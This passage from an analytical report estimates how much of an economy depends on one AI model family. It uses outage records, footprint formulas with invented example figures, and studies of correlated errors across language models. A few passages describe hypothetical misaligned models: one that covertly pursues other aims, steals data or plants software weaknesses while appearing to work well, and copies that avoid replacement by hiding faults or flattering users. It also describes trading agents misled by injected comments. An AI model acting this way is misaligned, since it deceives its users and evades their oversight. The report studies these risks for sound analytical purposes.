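The number of reports also reflects how many people noticed a failure. ChatGPT had only two severe days in the first quarter of 2026, yet it accounts for four of the five days with the most reports in the study, including roughly 68,000 on 2 December 2025. Like counts of website visits, the data are most informative about people who chat with a model and least informative about the automated work that an organisation might find hardest to do without.

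Some disruptions began outside the AI companies. On 20 October 2025 a fault in an Amazon database service spread to many other services, and nine days later a fault hit the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to applications. Users of AI products noticed both. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* lists cloud failures, rapid growth and more complex work by agents as causes of the rise in disruptions.

### Rivals that failed on the same afternoon

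A second supplier is a good backup only if it keeps working when the first fails. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within about three hours of each other. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), an unsigned blog post, collects details from the companies' status pages and users.

| Service | What failed | What kept working |
|---|---|---|
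| Claude | The website, the API and the coding tool, with errors from Opus models and Fable 5.1, between 13:26 and 16:16 UTC | Sonnet |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Some users got a "page not found" error, and some coding requests failed | Some accounts, and the page for people who had not logged in |
| Grok | Users saw a message that Grok had disconnected | Not reported |

It is less certain that Gemini was disrupted. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists Gemini among the services whose makers confirmed a disruption, but the entry is an AI-generated summary. The AI Downside had only users' reports for Gemini. Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* adds the coding tool Cursor to the affected services and notes that nobody had confirmed a common cause.

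Shared infrastructure is one possible explanation. A request to a chatbot passes through networks such as Cloudflare's before it reaches the model, which often runs on computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a specialist such as CoreWeave. Competing developers rent from the same few companies, so a single fault could stop several of their chatbots. ChatGPT's error pages carried Cloudflare's identifiers, and Cloudflare was reporting problems of its own at about that time. But Cloudflare handles so much web traffic that its name on an error page doesn't mean it caused the error.

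The symptoms are some reason to doubt that a single fault caused the outages. Claude's larger models failed while Sonnet kept answering, which would be odd if the network serving all of them had broken. ChatGPT's problem seemed to be between the login and the model. But a fault in a shared cloud could still have affected different parts of each service.

Alternatively, one failure may have caused the next. When ChatGPT stopped working, many of its users may have turned to Claude or Grok and overloaded them. This would explain why the failures overlapped without starting together, but nobody outside the companies has the traffic data to check.

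The failures that afternoon may also have been a coincidence. At the rates in Ookla's data for early 2026, Claude and ChatGPT would have a severe day on the same date by chance about once a quarter (39 × 2 ÷ 90 = 0.87). It would be much rarer for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all to fail within the same three hours. The afternoon is therefore moderate evidence that rivals' failures are connected, but only weak evidence of how they are connected.

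Even a small shared dependency greatly reduces the value of a backup. Suppose two services are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime instead comes from a fault in something they share, both are down for about nine and a half hours a year, more than ten times as long. Customers can rarely tell which case they are in, because developers don't usually publish which cloud or network each product relies on.

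Full protection would require a second model, already tested for the same task, on separate infrastructure. A second model on the same cloud could go down in the same outage, and running one model on two clouds doesn't help if the model itself is faulty.

Rivals would also need enough spare computing power. The federal removal affected only a small part of Claude's customers, so OpenAI, Google and xAI could easily absorb the work. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of enterprise API spending in late 2025. If all of that work moved at once, the other developers would have to handle about two-thirds more (40 ÷ 60). Spending is only a rough guide to computing needs, but replacement times measured at a few agencies probably understate how long a whole economy would need.

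Most short outages do little harm. During simultaneous outages of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa told staff and students that it had seen no direct effect on campus users. It also suggested using other tools for critical tasks, which is difficult when three of the most popular have failed. An hour's delay is manageable for a student finishing a summary, but it may keep hundreds of customers waiting if an agent approves their payments.

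### A model that keeps running

In all these cases the loss was obvious, so people could start looking for a replacement at once. A misaligned model would more likely keep doing its job well while also pursuing something else. Its users would see no error message and have no reason to switch.

The relevant period is then longer than the replacement time, because it includes the time people take to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do. If a department took three months to notice, one month to decide and six to replace the model, the model would have ten months of access. Outages and withdrawals provide evidence only about the six months of replacement.

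The Pentagon's experience also shows how dependence could keep a model in use after people had stopped trusting its maker. Officials called Claude a security risk in early March, but some classified systems still ran it in September. The dispute was about contract terms, and officials had no sign that Claude was acting against its users. If they had found sabotage, they would probably have switched it off much sooner and accepted the damage to their work, so six months is a poor estimate of how long an emergency removal would take.

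The June suspension shows that a developer can cut off a model within hours when it controls access. By Anthropic's account, only the Pentagon could cut off a model running on the Pentagon's networks. How quickly people could stop a misaligned model family would depend partly on who holds the running copies. If a third party had a copy of the weights, the developer and the Pentagon might both be unable to shut it down.

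Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. Work interrupted by an outage resumes once the service returns or a substitute takes over, but data stolen by a misaligned model would remain stolen, and any weaknesses it had hidden in software would stay there until someone found them.

A short replacement time also doesn't mean a deployment is safe. A trading firm with a rival developer's model on standby has low dependence by every test here, but a model with wide authority and bad aims could still lose the firm a lot of money before it switched.

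## Combining the measurements into one estimate

An estimate for a whole economy needs two totals, one for the action footprint and one for the dependence footprint. Both use the same figures for each sector and differ only in the last term.

### The two formulas

Each sector needs five numbers:

- **w** is the sector's weight, or its importance relative to the other sectors. The weights add up to 1.
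- **a** is the share of the sector's important functions that use any AI.
- **r** is the share of those AI-using functions that use the family.
- **g** is the share of the family's functions in which it can act without a person approving each action.
- **h** is the share of the family's functions that could not replace it within 30 days.

The totals add up the sectors:

Total adoption = sum of w × a

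Action footprint = sum of w × a × r × g

Dependence footprint = sum of w × a × r × h

The term r counts functions, so a share of spending is only a stand-in for it. The term should also include use through other companies' products. Like customer shares, the r values of all families can add up to more than 1.

All the figures in the following example are invented. The last two columns give each sector's contribution in percentage points.

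| Sector | w | a | r | g | h | Action | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Software | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.000 | 1.000 |
| Government | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 1.125 |
| Infrastructure | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Total | 1 | | | | | 5.6 | 3.1 |

Total adoption is 37.5%. The family is present in 16% of important functions, has authority in 5.6% and would be hard to replace in 3.1%. Software accounts for about 89% of the action footprint because it uses AI heavily and the family has a large share and a lot of authority there. Government is the largest part of the dependence footprint at 36%, followed by software at 32%.

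Adding 5.6% and 3.1% would count some functions twice, since a function can both give the family authority and depend on it. The share of functions that do at least one is between 7.1% and 8.7%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

### Evidence for each term

No survey measures *a* directly. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 86% of UK financial firms use AI, but a bank that uses it for one task out of fifty counts as an adopter. The example's value of 0.3 for finance would be right if those firms used AI in about 35% of their important functions. If they used it in 10%, *a* would be 0.09.

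The denominators of a and r also have to match. Only 17% of the AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey involved foundation models, so a family with half of those would have had 8.5% of the total. Combining a from the survey with r from a market study of language models would overstate the footprint almost sixfold.

The best data on authority come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses about a million tool calls (individual actions by agents) made through Anthropic's API. Claude classified each call from its context. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

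The remaining 27% is probably too low an estimate of g. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, and a person who is involved "in some way" may not approve each action. However, a customer's staff may review the work later, out of Anthropic's sight, which would make the estimate too high. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. The example's 0.5 for software is therefore high for early 2026 but not absurd.

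The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is a share of actions, while the formula is based on functions. If a job takes 100 actions and each independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the job has a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

For finance, estimates of authority differ enormously:

- In the 2026 UK survey, 2% of firms gave their agents a high degree of autonomy.
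- In the 2024 survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. That is about 13% of all uses.
- The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reports. That is about 58% of firms.

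Most of this gap probably comes from differences in how the surveys define autonomy. A loose definition would include an agent that can reorder office supplies. None of the three surveys uses the definition needed for g, so the value of g for finance could reasonably be anywhere from a few per cent to a half.

Executives' expectations about replacing an AI vendor conflict with their experience. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) describes a survey of 542 US decision-makers for Zapier, which sells software that connects applications and AI models. Of those surveyed, 89% thought they could switch AI vendors within four weeks, which would put h at about 0.11. But two-thirds had already tried to switch, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or taken much more effort than expected.

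Zapier benefits if companies worry about switching, and extra effort doesn't necessarily mean more than 30 days. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports a similar result from IBM, which also sells to these customers. In IBM's survey of 1,000 executives with Oxford Economics, 71% said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. Both surveys asked about whole companies. A company that can move nine functions in a week but needs three months for the tenth might truthfully call the switch difficult, yet its h would be 0.1.

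### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are only a placeholder. Economists usually weight each industry by its sales as a share of GDP, a method justified by Hulten's theorem (1978). Under the theorem, if an industry in an efficient economy becomes slightly less productive, total output falls by that loss multiplied by the industry's share. For example, if oil sales are 2% of GDP, a 1% fall in oil producers' efficiency reduces total output by 0.02% (Baqaee 2025, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*).

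This weight includes sales to other businesses, so it already reflects a supplier's position in the economy. The ratios add up to more than 1 because some sales are counted twice. Steel sold to a builder, for example, is counted again in the price of the building. The ratios therefore have to be divided by their total before they are used as w.

Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, show how a sector's position produces its weight. In their model, consumers spend equally on the products of n sectors, and each sector makes its product from labour and from other sectors' products. The influence v of sector i is

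vᵢ = α/n + (1 − α) × (sum over every sector j of wⱼᵢ × vⱼ)

Here α is labour's share of production, and wⱼᵢ is the share of sector j's inputs that come from sector i. A sector is influential if it supplies influential sectors. The influences add up to 1 and equal the sectors' shares of total sales.

In the most lopsided case, a star, one sector supplies all the inputs. Its influence is α/n + (1 − α), and every other sector's is α/n. Acemoglu and colleagues found that bought-in inputs averaged 55% of US production, which makes α 0.45. With four sectors, the hub then has a weight of 0.66 and the others 0.11 each, although consumers buy only a quarter of their goods from the hub. Applying these weights to the worked example gives:

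| Sector at the hub | Total adoption | Action footprint | Dependence footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 37.5% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Software | 60.9% | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| Infrastructure | 22.4% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

The action footprint is five times as large when software is at the hub as when infrastructure is, though the model family does the same work in both cases.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that the United States economy was closer to a star network than to a network of equals. In data for 1972 to 2002, the links between industries roughly doubled the effect of industry-level shocks on the variability of total output. Electric power was among the five largest direct suppliers to other industries. Banking was among the top five on a measure that also counts whether an industry supplies other major suppliers. These data are too old to show how central software has become.

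Even sales can badly understate a sector's importance, because Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the theorem gives them the same weight. But losing most of the country's electricity would do far more damage than losing most of Walmart, because shoppers can go to another store but few businesses can work without power.

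A necessity also takes a larger share of spending when it becomes scarce, so its weight rises during a crisis. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. Accounting for this increase raises Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

The dependence footprint covers sudden losses lasting weeks. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) models that situation, in which firms can't yet find new suppliers and prices haven't adjusted. Suppose that production of integrated circuits, a $500 billion market, drops by 5%. In the long run the cost is about $25 billion, or 5% of what buyers spend on the circuits. In the short run, 5% of the products that contain them can't be finished. Those products are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion.

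A small sector can therefore deserve a large weight. If the circuit makers were compared with an equally large industry that sells only to consumers, each would get half of the weight by sales. By the value of the final products that would stop, the circuit makers would get 91% (5 ÷ 5.5). The short-run weights are the better choice for a threshold of 30 days, because Elliott and Jackson cite evidence that firms can hardly substitute one input for another within a quarter but can do so to some extent within a year.

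The $250 billion is an upper limit for the case where every producer of the input is hit. If one model family disappears, functions that use its rivals keep working unless they need something from a function that has stopped. Short-run weights also count the same final product many times. A car, for example, is counted under circuits, steel and electricity because it needs all three. If the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, they rank sectors by importance, but the footprint no longer gives the percentage of output at risk.

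Debt is another reason to distrust sales weights. In a theoretical model, *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) finds that Hulten's theorem generally fails when firms commit to production with partial information and borrowing is costly. Sectors with small sales can then have a large effect on people's welfare.

All these weights measure lost production, which is a poor guide to the importance of government because national accounts value a court or an army mainly at what it costs to run. A model that could act for a tax authority or a defence ministry might matter far more than that institution's share of output, and no economic statistic would show this. Whoever combines the measurements therefore has to choose the weight for government by judgement and state that they have done so.

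Raising software's weight risks double counting. If software gets a high weight because every other sector runs its products, the analyst shouldn't also count code the model family wrote as use of the family in finance or infrastructure.

### Which uncertainty matters most

Each row of the next table shows how the worked example's result changes when one term moves across its range in all four sectors at once and the other terms stay fixed. The surveys of autonomy and switching informed the ranges for g and h in finance and software. Most of the ranges for government and infrastructure are guesses. For the weights, one sector at a time gets 0.5 and the other three share the rest equally.

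| Term | Finance | Software | Government | Infrastructure | Action footprint | Dependence footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.15–0.5 | 0.6–0.95 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.02–0.3 | 4.0–7.0% | 1.5–5.2% |
| r | 0.2–0.6 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.1–0.5 | 3.3–7.0% | 1.4–4.6% |
| g | 0.02–0.5 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.02–0.3 | 0.02–0.3 | 2.1–10.4% | No effect |
| h | 0.1–0.6 | 0.05–0.4 | 0.2–0.9 | 0.2–0.9 | No effect | 1.4–8.5% |
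| w | 0.17–0.5 | 0.17–0.5 | 0.17–0.5 | 0.17–0.5 | 3.8–10.4% | 2.6–3.6% |

Authority (g) is the largest source of uncertainty in the action footprint. The footprint grows almost fivefold between the low and high values of g, while the family's share, which most market research tries to measure, changes the footprint only about twofold. Software accounts for most of the effect of authority. Changing g in software alone moves the total from 2.6% to 8.6%.

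For the dependence footprint, the main uncertainty is replacement time, which has a sixfold range. Software again contributes the most uncertainty, although government is the largest part of the original estimate. Because AI does so much of the work in software, a modest error in h there affects many functions. The choice of weights hardly matters, since the sectors' contributions to dependence are fairly similar.

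With equal weights, the action footprint is 0.9% if every term is at its lowest value and 18% if every term is at its highest. The equivalent range for dependence is 0.4% to 19%. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but an estimate built from today's surveys gives little more than the order of magnitude.

The values also go out of date. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. Nearly half of all tool calls were for software engineering, so g in the other sectors is estimated from much less data and may change faster as agents spread.

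### The error from multiplying averages

The formulas are exact if g and h describe the family's own functions in each sector, but surveys usually describe all AI in a sector, whoever made it. Multiplying the family's share by a sector-wide average assumes that the family has the same share of high-authority work as of everything else.

In the example, the family has half of the AI-using functions in software, and models have authority in half of the sector's AI-using functions. Multiplying the two shares would give the family authority in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of these functions. But if the family has 80% of the high-authority functions and 20% of the rest, it has authority in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of them, even though its overall share and the sector's average authority are both still 50%. The action footprint then rises from 5.6% to 8.6%. If the 80% and 20% are swapped, the footprint falls to 2.6%.

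The missing term is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of (r × g) = average r × average g + covariance of r and g

In this example the covariance is 0.15, more than half as large as the product of the averages.

For families that specialise in difficult work, the true figure is probably higher than the product. In Anthropic's data, a human was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex. If customers send hard tasks to an expensive family and easy ones to a cheap rival, the expensive family will have more authority than its market share suggests.

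The same problem arises between sectors. Averaging the example's figures across the economy before multiplying gives an action footprint of 0.375 × 0.375 × 0.2 = 2.8%, half of the correct 5.6%, because a, r and g are all highest in software. The dependence footprint comes out too high, at 4.6% instead of 3.1%, because the sector that uses the most AI is also the one that can replace it most easily.

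Smaller categories reduce the error, for example by separating code suggestions from agents that release software on their own. A better method would skip the multiplication. Researchers could draw a random sample of important functions and ask, for each one, whether the family can act without approval and how long a replacement would take. If all functions are weighted equally and the true action footprint is 5.6%, an estimate from 400 functions would usually fall within about two percentage points of that figure. Respondents could still miss embedded use.

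## Whether copies of one family err alike, and whether rivals do too

The footprint formulas add up every function that a family serves, as if its copies were a single system. That is reasonable only if the copies tend to fail together and rival families tend to fail at other times. If copies failed independently, a large footprint would be little worse than the same work divided among many suppliers, and if rivals failed at the same time as the family, its own share would understate the risk.

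### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person left on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm had ranked the candidates independently, it might have corrected a mistake in the algorithm's list. Under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, the algorithm can always have a level of accuracy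 at which each firm gains by adopting it, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither adopted it. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because both firms then hire nearly the best people available.

Few organisations run exactly the same system, so Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that share parts. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same training data or the same base model will fail the same people more often. To test it, they divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject the same person 0.1% of the time. If the observed rate were 2%, the ratio would be 20.

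Sharing training data reliably raised the score, but sharing a base model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. How each user adapted the model mattered a great deal, so systems built on the same base model do not necessarily fail in the same ways.

### Errors, responses and goals

Copies of a model can resemble one another in three ways, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

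| What is alike | Example | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Two copies misread the same clause of a contract | A lot, mostly with multiple-choice questions |
| Responses to the same input | Two trading agents sell after reading the same report, whether or not selling is wise | A little, mostly in simulations |
| Goals | Two copies try to avoid replacement, one by hiding a fault and the other by flattering its user | Only traits that experimenters implanted |

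Errors are the easiest to study because an exam question has a known answer. The claim about strategic advantage depends on goals.

### How often different models give the same wrong answer

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses models' answers from two public leaderboards and includes only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. A regression then estimates how much each shared characteristic adds to the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer.

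| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected from random guessing | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

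HuggingFace's list consists mostly of open models, while Helm's includes commercial ones such as GPT and Claude. On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared developer to whether two models make the same mistakes. The best models from different companies, which compete for a bank's or a ministry's most important work, therefore tend to err alike.

Models from different companies can also have a hidden connection. On Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. If one does derive from the other, a customer who bought both for safety gains little from the second.

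In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms with the same vacancy each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If the firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. The different models' rankings were therefore much less alike than those of copies would be, but much more alike than independent random rankings. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because some applicants really are unsuitable.

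### A simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied responses instead of exam errors. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They estimated how strongly each model traded to close the gap, called the rest of its behaviour non-corrective, and compared that non-corrective behaviour across all 21 pairs of models.

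Model pairs with higher average capability, on either of two general measures, were more similar in their non-corrective behaviour. Sharing a provider made no significant difference (p = 0.39 with one measure and 0.28 with the other). This appears to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that sharing a developer had a small but clear effect.

Similarity matters because it limits the benefit of having many traders. If N traders' non-corrective actions each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two of them is ρ, then

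variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second, ρσ², does not depend on N, so it sets a floor on the variance of the average. Ross and colleagues estimated a single model's variance at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging over eight models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and adding more would hardly lower it further. If the models were independent, averaging over eight would reduce it to about 0.003.

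Models then traded in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Each run used one of three models: two versions of Claude and one of Gemini. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the model's share of the traders rose, so similar behaviour helped. In a second experiment, every agent received eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. When models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models had done so 100% of the time with neutral comments.

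The agents were partly following instructions, so this tested their gullibility as much as their judgement. No run mixed model families, so the experiment doesn't show directly whether a mixed market would have been safer. But the comments misled all three models when each was tested alone, which suggests that mixing them would have helped little, since a common input can make agents move together even if they don't communicate.

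### Whether 21 pairs could reveal a provider effect

The result about providers is much weaker than it sounds. The paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whichever seven took part, only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. With so few, a provider effect would have to be nearly twice the standard deviation between pairs to have an 80% chance of being detected, even if all the pairs were independent. The comparison could easily miss an effect as small as the ones Kim and colleagues found with hundreds of models.

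The pairs aren't independent either, because each model appears in six of them. One eccentric model would lower six correlations at once. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, set out the consequence for an average over M models:

variance of the average = 4 × (variance between models)/M + (remaining variance)/(number of pairs)

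The first term falls only when researchers add models, and it tends to dominate. In Tieman and Markou's data, differences between models accounted for 61–85% of the variation in how pairs ranked on shared errors. The 21 pairs formed from seven models therefore provide closer to seven observations than 21. This also weakens the finding about capability if the regression treated the pairs as independent, as it probably did. Other evidence supports that finding, but the finding about providers rests on three pairs.

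Those three pairs were also unusual examples of models from the same family. Llama 3.2 3B scored 34.7% on a general knowledge test, while Llama 4 Scout scored 75.2%, and the two OpenAI models were just as far apart. At least one of these two pairs must have been among the three. Successive flagship versions of Claude or GPT are probably much more alike.

Tieman and Markou agree that a provider's name is a weak guide to independence, and propose measuring the models' outputs instead. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. For each of the 703 possible pairs, they measured how much space a compression program could save by compressing the two models' texts together, after removing the effect of how often each character appears. Pairs whose texts had less in common gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest (a correlation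 of −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning) but ran in the same direction on all ten. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. A buyer who wants a second model as a safeguard could use a test like this to choose one.

### Copies compared with rivals

Unlike these studies, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) compares copies of one model with rivals on the same task. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, such as how many piano tuners work in a city, and collected 2.51 million answers. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models.

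Another formula turns a correlation into the number of independent answers that N correlated answers are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty answers from copies of one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models are equivalent to 1.65. Asking a model 30 times and averaging the results reduced its error by only 1.7% in the median case. Letting copies discuss their answers made them agree much more but barely changed the error they shared.

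An appendix by Ross and colleagues suggests a way to interpret the gap between the two correlations. It divides behaviour into a part common to all models, a part specific to a family and a part specific to one agent. Rivals share only the common part, while copies also share the family part. Applying this division roughly to Fortuna and Bertalanič's figures suggests that about 59% of the variation in errors is common to models in general, 32% is specific to one model and 9% is specific to a single answer. So a model has some blind spots of its own, but more that it shares with its rivals.

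This result concerns copies of one version. Different models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than models from different families. Judging by errors alone, copies with identical weights form a real unit, but one developer's versions taken together may not.

The models in that study had at most 72 billion weights, and most were far smaller. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested frontier models as judges that choose the better of two responses. On one benchmark, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

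*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to those of a Gemma checker than to those of a smaller Qwen model. With so few models, this could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the larger studies, which found that capability predicts shared errors better than family does.

### Why the baseline matters

All these figures depend on what counts as independent. Suppose two unrelated models each get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 50%, so a calculation from accuracy alone predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on half the questions. This actually happens on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), and their errors have a correlation of 0.64, only because both models find the same questions hard.

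*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for each question's difficulty. Most of the apparent similarity shrank, and some correlations turned slightly negative.

That doesn't prove that the models are independent, because difficulty has to be estimated from the models themselves. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, almost no correlation remained, because the method had classified any question those models all got wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. For Helm, they couldn't tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the method can't detect their correlation. On HuggingFace, whose models are more varied, two clusters remained, and they corresponded more closely to who had made the models than to any subject the models were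 good at. This is some of the better evidence that origin matters, at least among open models.

The right baseline depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how many banks could make the same mistake on the same day should use the raw correlation between errors, because customers suffer whether the cause was a hard case or a shared flaw. Someone looking for a hidden trait shared by a family's models should adjust for the difficulty of the cases first.

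Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation between frontier judges' errors hardly changed. But they measured difficulty by the mistakes of small open models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. Difficulty for small models may be a poor guide to difficulty for large ones, so the adjustment couldn't have removed much of its effect. Mistakes in the benchmark could also explain part of the result. If 2% of its official answers were wrong, they could account for a quarter of the errors of a judge that scores 92%, and good judges would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

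*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has a similar problem. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about the world. The correlation shows that consulting all three models adds little, but it is weak evidence that they have the same biases.

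### How copies come to differ

The correlation of 0.906 is for copies that received the same question in the same words. In practice, one copy may have a bank's instructions and another a hospital's.

Different prompts can make copies of a model err quite differently. Hossain and colleagues' main group of judges was five open models, each with two prompt formats, so two judges from the same family were one model with different prompts. These pairs' errors were less alike than those of different models on one dataset (by 0.078), but more alike on another (by 0.19). Changing the format can therefore matter as much as changing the model, though not reliably. Random variation matters much less. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more varied, the error of a team of copies changed by about 1% at most.

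Shared prompts can also produce similar errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable pattern across questions in one model's errors when the model drew each answer independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. A company that gives thousands of agents the same standard instructions may be adding a common fault of its own, which could affect agents from several model families.

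Fine-tuning has a comparable effect. Bommasani and colleagues found that models stayed more alike when users froze the base model and trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the whole model. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, two judges made from the same Qwen model, differing only in the random seed used in training, had errors with a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Separately trained derivatives of one model were thus more alike than different models were, but far from identical.

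Retraining can't remove every shared error, however. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes failures caused by chance in training from those caused by gaps in the data. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of mishandling a rare type of loan applicant. If the cause is chance in training, five models trained separately on the same data will all mishandle that applicant about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If the cause is a 20% chance that the shared data contain no such applicants, all five will fail together 20% of the time. Rival developers train on much of the same public text, so gaps in that text are one plausible reason their models share errors.

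The same error can have different consequences depending on a copy's permissions. If two copies misread the same exclusion in an insurance policy, the one that drafts letters produces a wrong draft, while the one that pays claims makes a wrong payment. A benchmark would score the two the same. Permissions also determine what a copy can look up, so one with access to past claims might notice the mistake.

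### The case for monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than most critics suppose. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 paper that made the problem well known. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people are left without one, which answers part of the most common objection, that people whom one algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. With three candidates and two jobs, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether the firms use the same random ranking or different ones. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination than dozens.

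They take more seriously the objection that many algorithms together hold more information than one. They reply that a single system could combine all the algorithms and do at least as well, although they are unsure whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), another theoretical paper, bounds the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there.

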